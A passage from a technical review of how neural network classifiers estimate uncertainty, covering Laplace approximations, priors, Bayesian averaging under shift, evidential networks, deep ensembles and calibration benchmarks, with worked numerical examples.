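where s² is the prior variance, I is the identity matrix and H is the curvature of the training loss, summed over the training examples. High curvature in some direction means that a small change to the weights would spoil the fit, so the variance in that direction is low. With a prior variance of 16, a direction with no curvature keeps its variance of 16, while a curvature of 1 lowers it to 0.94 and a curvature of 100 lowers it to 0.01. Engineers can add this approximation to a finished network without retraining it.

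### A limit below 1

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to stop a two-class ReLU network from becoming certain at infinity. The other layers stay fixed and turn the input into a feature vector φ. If the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit gap has mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ. The confidence is then approximately

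sigmoid( |μ·φ| / √(1 + (π/8) × φᵀΣφ) )

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is softmax for two classes. Since π/8 is about 0.39, this is the same divisor that SNGP uses. It never changes the sign of the logit gap, so the predicted label stays the same.

Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in a straight line, so far from the data φ is close to αu for some fixed vector u. The mean of the logit gap is then proportional to α, and so is its standard deviation. The 1 under the square root becomes negligible and α cancels, which leaves a constant. The numerator, |μ·u|, is at most ‖μ‖ × ‖u‖, and uᵀΣu is at least λ × ‖u‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. Hence

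confidence at infinity ≤ sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) × λ) )

If ‖μ‖ is 4, the limit is 0.83 when λ is 16, 0.998 when λ is 1, and 0.999999998 when λ is 0.1. The last two limits are below 1 but still allow high confidence. Because the curvature adds up over the training examples, more data tend to lower λ and weaken the bound.

The theorem applies to the approximate formula. With exact averaging over the same Gaussian, nearly every setting of the weights gives one class a probability close to 1 far from the data, so confidence tends to the share of settings that predict the more common class. That share can be as high as 0.84 when λ is 16 and 0.99997 when λ is 1. It is always below 1 because a Gaussian always gives some probability to weights that predict the other class. A two-class network of this kind therefore meets version A for every setting of the weights, but the limit on confidence differs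 between trained networks.

Raising the prior variance lowers this limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar pictures. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance to get both good predictions on familiar pictures and low confidence on random noise. The design therefore ensures that a limit exists, but how low it is depends partly on tuning with noise.

They also tested networks with more than two classes, which the theorem doesn't cover. The table gives average confidence. "All layers" refers to a Laplace approximation that covers every layer and simplifies the covariance.

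| Trained on | Shown | Ordinary | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.929 |
| Handwritten digits | Noise × 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.928 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.430 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.618 |

The last-layer method worked very well on magnified noise for CIFAR-10, but hardly at all for digits. It cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence by 17 points on house numbers and by 4 points on familiar pictures. The AUROC barely changed, from 95.8% to 96.4%, so the main benefit was lower confidence rather than better detection. The method is also fast, taking 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer version.

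### Variance that grows with the cube of distance

The limit stays above one half because the mean and standard deviation of the logit gap grow at the same rate. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, by the same three researchers, makes the standard deviation grow faster than the mean.

The method adds an infinite series of ReLU units to the network's input, each switching on slightly farther from the origin than the last. Their weights are random with mean zero, so they add variance without changing the average logits. A unit that switches on at distance c contributes variance proportional to (t − c)² at distance t. With finitely many units, the total variance eventually grows as t². With infinitely many evenly spaced units, the number of active units also grows with distance, and integrating (t − c)² from c = 0 to c = t gives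 t³/3. The total has a simple formula, so the units don't need to be stored.

In the next table, the mean logit gap at distance t is 4t and the network's own variance is t². The last column adds t³ to this variance.

| Distance | Confidence, variance t² | Confidence, variance t² + t³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.967 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.654 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.516 |

The mean grows with t and the standard deviation now grows with t^1.5, so their ratio shrinks like 1/√t and confidence tends to one half. For K classes, by the theorem, every class's probability tends to 1/K along every ray, whatever the trained weights. This is much stronger than version A, but it falls short of version B because it gives no distance beyond which the probabilities are nearly equal.

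Near the training data the added variance is tiny, so the method preserves accuracy but hardly affects ordinary unfamiliar pictures. The researchers therefore added the same kind of units to the network's hidden layers, where unfamiliar pictures may lie farther from familiar ones. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures and averaged the results over five collections of unfamiliar pictures. The digit network accepted 3.9% of unfamiliar pictures, down from 24.8% with the last-layer Laplace method. For CIFAR-10 the share fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%, or to 24.2% when noise images also helped set how much variance to add.

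Tuning on noise slightly worsened calibration on familiar pictures. When the researchers used small natural images instead, detection improved further and calibration got worse again. They explain that a single scale for each layer's added variance can't be high for unfamiliar pictures and low for the familiar ones next to them.

### What the prior decides

Both theorems describe the limit at infinity. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that at finite distances, a Bayesian network's uncertainty depends heavily on the prior. They imagine a model that considers only two rules, which give different answers everywhere. For example, the rules could be y = x and y = x + 1, with training inputs between 0 and 1. After a few examples that fit y = x, the model settles on that rule and is as certain at x = 1,000 as at x = 0.5. The model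 has applied Bayesian inference correctly, but if the true relationship changes slope at x = 2, its answer at x = 1,000 is a confident error.

Young's example with the hidden coin has the opposite outcome. The prior includes both results of the coin flip and the data can't favour either, so exact Bayesian averaging stays at 50%. Bayes' rule is the same in both examples, but only this prior contains a rival explanation that fits the data equally well. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal to keep a posterior over theories of the world would depend on its prior in the same way.

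A neural network's architecture and its prior over weights together determine a prior over functions. The implications of that prior are hard to see from the weights, but infinitely wide networks with suitable priors are equivalent to Gaussian processes, for which D'Angelo and Henning could compute the posterior exactly. When a Gaussian process's correlations fade with distance, as in SNGP, its uncertainty roughly indicates where the data are. In ReLU networks, the prior variance instead rises with squared distance from the origin, wherever the training data lie, and the correlation between two inputs doesn't simply follow the distance between them.

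On a two-dimensional task, the uncertainty of the infinitely wide ReLU network followed the data less closely than that of the distance-based process. Moderately wide networks gave similar results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but highly accurate method for sampling weights from the posterior, so the problem was not just a poor approximation. In another test, with a ReLU network that distinguished two handwritten digits, uncertainty was much lower for one picture of clothing than for one of the test digits. These were the most extreme pictures the researchers found, so they show that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, but not by how much.

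Choosing a better prior can help, but only within limits. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations behave much like the distance-based process, at least on tasks with few dimensions. This architecture improves the uncertainty estimates, but it again relies on straight-line distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between images. Other methods shape the weight prior to produce the desired functions, but only within a region that someone must specify in advance, and nobody can list every unfamiliar input.

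A prior that makes a model cautious can also make it less accurate. When the data followed a repeating pattern, a model whose prior assumed repetition had a mean squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for a model with the distance-based prior, though the error margins were wide. The model that assumed repetition was also confident far outside the training range, which is correct if the pattern continues there.

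### When averaging makes predictions worse

A good Bayesian approximation can also be less accurate than ordinary training on changed inputs. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigates why this happened with a network called ResNet-20. On normal CIFAR-10 pictures, the network was about 5 percentage points more accurate with HMC than with ordinary training. On heavily pixelated pictures that people could still recognise, its accuracy was 44% with HMC and 69% with ordinary training.

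In a training set of handwritten digits, for example, the pixels near the border are black, with a value of zero, in every picture. A weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero during training, so the data contain no information about it and its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks that weight to zero, but each network drawn from the posterior has a random value there. Suppose a unit has 100 such weights with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and a bright frame raises all 100 border pixels to 1. In a network drawn from the posterior, the frame shifts the unit's input by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, while the ordinary network is unaffected.

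Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relationship, such as two pixels that always match. In convolutional networks, the relationship has to hold within the small patches that the first layer reads. They tested this by adding noise to images of digits. Noise in directions where the training images hardly vary hurt the Bayesian network much more than the ordinary one, while noise in directions where they vary most hurt both about equally.

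Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more confident errors. If the random weights make the sampled networks disagree, their average prediction should become less confident, and this often seems to happen. Across the damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, a small Bayesian network had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE) than an ordinary one, but its ECE was higher at the highest severity of pixelation and of one type of noise. Sampling networks that differ in the unseen directions was therefore not a reliable way to detect the errors that those differences caused.

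Izmailov and colleagues argue against using the Bayesian network only to flag strange inputs and ignoring its answers on them, because a good measure of uncertainty shouldn't flag a slightly damaged but recognisable picture. They propose a different prior, EmpCov, which gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. EmpCov brought calibration close to that of deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks and can serve as a rough form of Bayesian averaging. However, the Bayesian network still did worse than an ordinarily trained one on pictures with altered contrast.

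EmpCov can also leave a network confident on unfamiliar pictures. A network that nearly ignores the border will keep its answer when a bright frame appears around a digit, which is correct. But it is also unlikely to become uncertain when the border contains the only sign that a picture is unfamiliar. This resembles feature collapse, and the training pictures alone can't show which changes the network should ignore.

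HMC is far too slow for most uses. Even the small networks in these experiments took hours on eight graphics cards or similar hardware. Ordinary approximations stay closer to a conventionally trained network, so they largely avoid the accuracy problem, but they have other weaknesses.

### Gaps between clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can also lie between two groups of training examples, where a limit at infinity is irrelevant. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong and Burt (2019) studied two popular approximations in such gaps. The mean-field method treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during prediction and averages the results of many runs.

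Foong and Burt proved that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in some simple cases neither method can be much more uncertain between two well-separated regions than inside them. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) states that, under certain conditions, the mean-field variance at a point between two others can't exceed the sum of the variances at those two. If the variance is 0.1 at each end, it can be at most 0.2 in the middle, even if there is no data there. Foong and Burt found strong evidence that exact averaging doesn't have this problem and that the approximation causes it.

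They also proved that the restriction disappears for deep networks, where both methods can in principle represent flexible patterns of uncertainty. Training may not find those patterns, though, and Foong and Burt found that similar failures can persist in deeper networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* reports a more encouraging artificial example, in which a mean-field network with one hidden layer showed little extra uncertainty in the gap, while one with three layers showed a lot, though still less than HMC. So a shallow architecture can make correct uncertainty impossible under these approximations, and adding depth removes that barrier but doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty will be correct.

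### Evidential networks

Evidential networks avoid averaging over weights. In a single pass, they output a whole distribution over the class probabilities. The idea comes from counting. Suppose someone has seen N examples, of which s belong to the first of two classes, and the prior acts like α imaginary examples of each class. The estimated probability of the first class is

(s + α) / (N + 2α)

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, use this formula to show how much the prior matters when data are scarce. After one example of the first class, the estimate approaches 1 as α approaches zero, but is 0.67 if α is 1 and 0.52 if α is 10.

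An evidential classifier learns to produce such counts for each input. It outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes, and the usual design adds one imaginary example per class:

p(class k) = (eₖ + 1) / (total evidence + K)

With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets a probability of 0.1. Evidence of 90 for "cat" and none for the rest gives "cat" 0.91. Evidence of 45 each for "cat" and "dog" gives both 0.46, and the large total indicates that the picture is familiar but ambiguous. The counts are meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

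This formula does not make the evidence shrink as inputs move away from the training data. If a ReLU network computes the evidence, it changes linearly with distance far from the data, just as logits do. Suppose the evidence for "cat" is 5t at distance t and the other classes have none. The probability of "cat" is then 0.40 at t = 1, 0.85 at t = 10 and 0.98 at t = 100, and it approaches 1 as t grows. The basic design therefore fails even version A, and any reduction in confidence on unfamiliar inputs has to come from training.

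### Why the evidence is not a count

Training cannot directly teach a network how much it knows, because the data contain labels, not amounts of knowledge. Suppose 70% of the training pictures with a certain appearance are cats and the rest are dogs. One common loss averages the cross-entropy over the distribution that the network outputs. If the network outputs counts of 7 for cats and 3 for dogs, this loss is 0.664. With counts of 70 and 30 it is 0.616, and as the counts grow without limit in the same ratio, it falls toward 0.611. The loss is always lowest with infinite counts, whether the training set contained ten such pictures or ten million.

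*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on search results, cites proofs that an evidential loss is lowest when the distribution puts all its probability on one point. Young also cites a proof that training a model to minimise a loss doesn't reward it for accurately expressing its uncertainty about the probabilities.

In practice, developers add a penalty for distributions that are too concentrated. This keeps the counts finite, but their size depends on the strength of the penalty. If the loss and the penalty are both averaged over the training examples, ten times as many examples of the same kind won't change the balance between them. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) describes the result as an "uncertainty budget" that the penalty imposes. It compares evidential outputs with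 a reference distribution and concludes that their epistemic uncertainty can't be interpreted quantitatively. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen and Wornell, 2024) builds on earlier findings that this uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data, although uncertainty from missing data should.

At the other extreme, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training signal disappears for examples to which the network assigns zero evidence, so the network can't learn from the examples it most needs to learn from.

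Defenders accept much of this and make a smaller claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* treats evidential learning as a useful rule of thumb, arguing that a penalty favouring spread-out distributions, together with stopping training early, keeps the output from collapsing to a point and can give a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking them, so the evidence can help even if its absolute size means nothing. Shen and Wornell say that evidential methods are better understood as a type of detector for unfamiliar inputs, and that when they work well, it is despite poor estimates of uncertainty. They suggest combining these methods with uncertainty about the model itself, though this loses some of the speed.

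Training on unfamiliar examples would presumably help, as it does for ordinary classifiers. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which applies the idea to predicting numbers, says that such examples would likely improve its method but that needing them is often a serious limitation.

### Recent comparisons

Evidential networks did poorly in a recent benchmark even when only the ranking of inputs by uncertainty mattered. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a paper named after their software package for uncertainty methods, compared many methods using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, running each three times. In the first test, the models could decline to classify the pictures they were most uncertain about, and the score was their accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rates of declining. A single ordinary network did very well, and the two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, did consistently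 worse.

The second test measured how well epistemic uncertainty separated ImageNet pictures from close-ups of textures and photographs of plants and animals. Several methods clearly beat the ordinary network, but the evidential ones were again among the worst. These included PostNet, even though it derives its counts from a model of how common an input's features are, which should in principle lower the evidence for unfamiliar inputs. Both tests used one architecture. Neither measured whether the stated probabilities were right, so they don't show how often evidential networks make errors at, say, 0.99 confidence.

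Grefsrud and colleagues had earlier tested six methods on three artificial two-class datasets with known true probabilities. The four methods that used neural networks were two kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the four neural methods consistently became more uncertain where training data were missing. The researchers warn against generalising from three small datasets. But the data were so simple that the failures can't be due to the difficulty of measuring distance between photographs.

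## Deep ensembles and calibration measured under shift

The ensembles that Grefsrud and colleagues tested didn't reliably flag gaps in the training data, but deep ensembles have performed best in many larger comparisons of uncertainty methods, including the one by Postels and colleagues. Their success is relevant here because an ensemble needs no special architecture.

### Training several networks and averaging them

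A deep ensemble is a set of copies of an ordinary network, each trained on the whole training set. Each copy, called a member, starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different random order, so the members end up with different weights. For a new input, the ensemble averages the probabilities its members compute. The members can train at the same time on separate machines, but ten of them need ten times the computing and storage of one.

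Averaging never raises confidence above the members' average confidence, and it lowers it whenever members favour different classes. To measure how much they disagree, researchers use entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one class has all of the probability:

entropy(p) = −Σₖ pₖ × log pₖ

disagreement = entropy of the average − average of the members' entropies

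Suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes. The first three columns give the probability of the first class.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Ensemble | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The ensemble's probabilities are the same in the last two rows, but for different reasons. In the second row, both members split their probability between classes, as they might for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. In the third row, each member assigns a fairly high probability to a different class. Researchers therefore usually treat the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. They hope that members will agree near the training data, which constrain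 them all, and disagree elsewhere.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They made 80 damaged versions of each of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, using 16 types of damage, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The labels stayed the same, so a model could still classify the damaged pictures correctly.

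They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. They also tested stochastic variational inference (SVI), which trains a separate Gaussian for each weight, and versions of dropout and SVI that apply only to the last layer. The table summarises the expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 damaged test sets, half of which had an ECE between the lower and upper quartiles.

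| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.148 |
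| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the damage increased. The ensemble had the lowest upper quartile on both datasets, so its advantage was largest where the shift did the most harm. Five members provided most of the gain, and increasing the ensemble to 50 helped only a little more.

Good calibration on undamaged images did not predict good calibration under heavy damage. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower calibration error than the ensemble at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031) but a much higher one at the upper quartile (0.180 against 0.110). Damage widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the temperature stays at the value that suited undamaged images.

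The ensemble did not perform best on every task. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, SVI was the best method, although it had the lowest accuracy on normal digits and was too hard to train on ImageNet. To test ad-click prediction under shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categories in the data with random ones. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, about the same as the ordinary network's 0.097 and worse than dropout's 0.085. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113.

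Confident errors remained common even where the ensemble led. It was the best method by a wide margin on a mixture of DNA from familiar and new kinds of bacteria. But for every method, less than 65% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right, when good calibration would have made at least 90% right. Any label given to a new kind of bacterium is wrong, so the share that were right depends on how much of the test DNA comes from new kinds.

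### Families of architecture

All the methods in that benchmark used the same few networks. Guo and colleagues had found that a network's depth and width affect its calibration, and their results suggested that larger, more accurate networks would be less well calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families to test whether this was still true.

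The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, two of the best-calibrated families, used no convolutions, the small filters that slide across a picture in networks such as ResNet-50. The Vision Transformer applies a design from language models to images, and MLP-Mixer uses only simple fully connected layers. Their calibration worsened more slowly than the other families' as the damage to ImageNet pictures increased. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on familiar pictures, but in most families they were better calibrated on heavily damaged ones.

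Minderer and colleagues tested whether something other than architecture could explain the differences in calibration between model families. They compared BiT models, which are based on ResNet, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, one BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. Network size didn't explain the differences between families either. Architecture therefore remains a plausible cause, but the families also differed in how their developers trained them, and Minderer and colleagues present its role as a hint.

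Minderer and colleagues' results seem to contradict the 2019 benchmark in one respect, because the model families with the best calibration on familiar pictures also tended to have the best calibration on new photographs, drawings and ImageNet-A. But Ovadia and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the uncertainty method in the 2019 benchmark, while Minderer and colleagues compared networks. Temperature scaling can improve calibration on familiar pictures without changing anything the network has learned, whereas a better network may improve calibration on both familiar and new pictures.

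Such comparisons also depend on how calibration is measured. Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate networks in one set of BiT models had higher or lower ECE depending on the number of bins used. Better calibration also doesn't always make a classifier more useful. They compared one BiT network with another whose error rate was 8 percentage points lower but whose ECE was 0.009 higher. When users could abstain on uncertain images for a fixed penalty, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty at abstention rates of up to 70%.

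### Newer networks

Some later networks are underconfident on familiar pictures. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of ImageNet pictures and had an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. The newer networks' calibration errors came mainly from underconfidence.

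The newer networks became better calibrated under shift. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Calibration can improve this way when a network starts out underconfident. Suppose its average confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.87, and damage to the pictures lowers these to 0.68 and 0.70. The gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02 because accuracy fell further than confidence, though the network has not become better at distinguishing its mistakes from its correct predictions.

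Recalibration removes that margin. In this example, a lower temperature that raises confidence to 0.87 on familiar pictures might also raise it to 0.77 on damaged ones, where accuracy is still 0.70. Hekler and colleagues found this effect in EVA. At the highest level of damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.034, and every other recalibration method they tried also raised it.

They also fine-tuned the networks on four kinds of medical image, including X-rays and ultrasound. On these images, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new, which reverses the ranking Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. Architecture evidently affects calibration, but the best architecture for one kind of image may be a poor choice for another.

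Ensembles have kept their advantage in broader comparisons. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real-world shifts, such as a different mammography scanner or tissue stain. Fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, gave much better calibration than training from scratch. Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models did best overall.

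Under shift, recalibrating each member before averaging worked better than recalibrating the finished ensemble, probably because recalibrating last, on familiar data, can restore confidence that averaging has removed. For single networks, the most effective remedy was adding a few pictures unrelated to the task, such as close-ups of textures, to the recalibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that gains under shift often made calibration on familiar data worse, and that recent methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simpler ones.

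Foundation models can still be badly calibrated under a shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images on images covered with increasing amounts of cloud. At one level of cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling only changed it to 0.403. Ensembles helped but left large errors. A Gaussian process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. In the 2019 benchmark, by contrast, a Gaussian process last layer did no better on CIFAR-10 than the weak last-layer methods.

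### Members that make the same mistake

All these results describe what trained ensembles did on particular tests. A guarantee against confident errors would require the members to disagree wherever they are wrong, and nothing in an ensemble's design ensures this.

Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks to predict 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre, using points from a limited range of r. Outside that range, the ensemble's average error was 2.42, but the spread of its members' predictions was only 0.09 times as large, or about 0.2. A user who took the spread as an estimate of the error would have greatly underestimated it.

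The cause is the shape that all the members share. Suppose the training range ends at r = 2, where the correct value is 0.25 and the curve's slope is −0.25. Every member that fits the data well has about that slope at the edge, and the architecture makes it continue in a straight line if no more units switch. Three members with slopes of −0.24, −0.25 and −0.26 would predict −0.23, −0.25 and −0.27 at r = 4. The correct value is 0.06, so the average prediction is off by 0.31, while the standard deviation of the predictions is only 0.016.

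Rocha and colleagues also trained an ensemble whose members first compute r, the distance from the centre, exactly and then learn how the value depends on it. Turning a point around the centre doesn't change r, so it doesn't change these networks' predictions either. At unseen angles their error was 0.046, about the same as on familiar points, and their spread was 1.85 times the error, a cautious overestimate. But the built-in symmetry gave no protection at unseen distances, where the error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble, and the spread was again unreliable.

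The same thing can happen in classification. If several networks learn to tell cats from dogs by the same feature, they may all classify an airplane with that feature as a cat.

### Certainty that stops changing

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that when one feature of an input is multiplied by a growing factor and the others stay fixed, four common measures of certainty for averages of ReLU networks settle at fixed values far from the data: the highest probability, the variance of the members' probabilities, the entropy of the average, and the disagreement defined above. The feature could be a measurement in a patient's record, for example. Hein and colleagues had instead multiplied the whole input by a growing factor α.

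The proof considers each ensemble member separately. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, the input eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes linearly. The theorem assumes that every logit has a nonzero slope in every feature, so all the logits go to plus or minus infinity and the softmax probabilities approach fixed values. The average over finitely many members therefore converges too, as does any measure computed from it.

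The theorem gives no value for this final level. If no two classes have the same slope in the growing feature, each member's confidence in one class tends to 1, and the ensemble's confidence tends to the share of members that predict the most common class. For a five-member ensemble split three to two, confidence tends to 0.6 and disagreement to 0.67. If all five predict the same class, confidence tends to 1 and disagreement to 0. An ensemble of ReLU networks therefore doesn't meet version A, because nothing in its design prevents all its members from predicting the same class.

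Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this on a dataset of two interlocking crescents. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large areas of constant uncertainty stretching away from the data. These areas were less apparent for an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. The exceptions to the theorem lay mostly along boundaries between classes. When a boundary runs parallel to the direction in which a feature grows, the input never moves away from the boundary, and the theorem's assumption about slopes fails. More varied ensemble members can produce more of these exceptions, which may help detect unfamiliar inputs, but Ulmer and Cinà expect this help to be unreliable.

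This is compatible with the theorem by Kristiadi and colleagues, in which a Gaussian over the last layer's weights keeps confidence below 1 at infinity. In both results confidence settles to a limit, but they average over different numbers of networks. A Gaussian always includes some weight settings that favour the other class, but a small sample from it may not. If 84% of the settings favour one class, as in the earlier example with a variance of 16, five networks drawn at random would all favour it about 42% of the time, and their average confidence would then tend to 1.

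Ulmer and Cinà's proof doesn't apply to the method with infinitely many ReLU units, because new units keep switching on as the input moves outward.

### What the number of members limits

The number of members in an ensemble also limits how much they can disagree. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026), which argues for modelling how plausible the inputs themselves are, shows that the entropy of an ensemble of M members can exceed the average entropy of its members by at most log M. This difference measures disagreement as how much the answer depends on which member gives it, and a choice among M members carries at most log M of information.

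Disagreement among five members can be at most 1.61, whereas the entropy of ten equal probabilities is 2.30. Disagreement reaches this maximum when each member is certain of a different class, which gives each of those classes an average probability of 0.2. A more unfamiliar input cannot produce more disagreement, so inputs that differ in unfamiliarity may get the same score.

This ceiling matters more for ranking strange inputs than for preventing confident errors, since an ensemble at the ceiling has a confidence of only 0.2. Unanimous errors are more serious. Aldomà and colleagues point out that if every member extrapolates confidently to the same wrong answer, the ensemble's entropy stays low, because the members can only disagree over explanations that at least one of them has learned.

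One study tested a five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 pictures and 20% pictures of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 pictures, and disagreement among the members was not systematically higher for the house numbers. The study then removed the most uncertain pictures and measured accuracy on the rest. Disagreement was the worst guide to which pictures to remove. The members' average entropy and the ensemble's confidence both worked better, although in theory disagreement is the part of total entropy that should respond to unfamiliar inputs.

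Aldomà and colleagues got much better results when they multiplied the ensemble's confidence by a measure of how common each picture was, but they used the true value, which nobody has in practice. This value is hard to estimate for photographs, as with the density models in CCU, and they acknowledge that generative models sometimes rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones.

### An ensemble or one larger network

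If disagreement is such a weak signal, ensembles must succeed for another reason. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that ensembles do well under shift mainly because they are better predictors, and that a suitable larger network would do as well.

They measured uncertainty as 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which has a convenient property:

ensemble's uncertainty = variance between members + members' average uncertainty

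When two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50, each member's own is 0.18, and the variance between them is 0.32. Averaging their predictions gives a Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, that is lower than the members' average score by this same variance. If the first class is correct, the members score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82, while the ensemble scores 0.50, which is 0.32 lower. The reduction is the same if the second class is correct.

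Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As others had found, members disagreed more on shifted pictures than on familiar ones. But each member was also less certain about the shifted pictures. Among pictures with the same average member uncertainty, members disagreed almost as much on familiar ones as on shifted ones. Differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. So once a user knows how uncertain the individual members are, their disagreement adds little information about whether a picture is shifted.

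The next test compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on familiar CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 also tended to occur on the same pictures, with correlations of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the new one. Across many more networks, performance on familiar data predicted performance on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they combined different architectures.

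Ovadia and colleagues had earlier found that doubling the number of filters in their ordinary and dropout networks made them no more accurate or better calibrated at medium to high levels of damage. This differs from Abe and colleagues' result but is compatible with it, because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar data, and making a network wider doesn't ensure that it will. Their claim is about what a well-chosen larger network can do, and finding one may take some effort.

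All of the pictures in the shifted datasets that Abe and colleagues used still belonged to the original classes. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a photosphere or any other object outside those classes. The weak signal that Aldomà and colleagues found with house numbers is more direct evidence about such objects.

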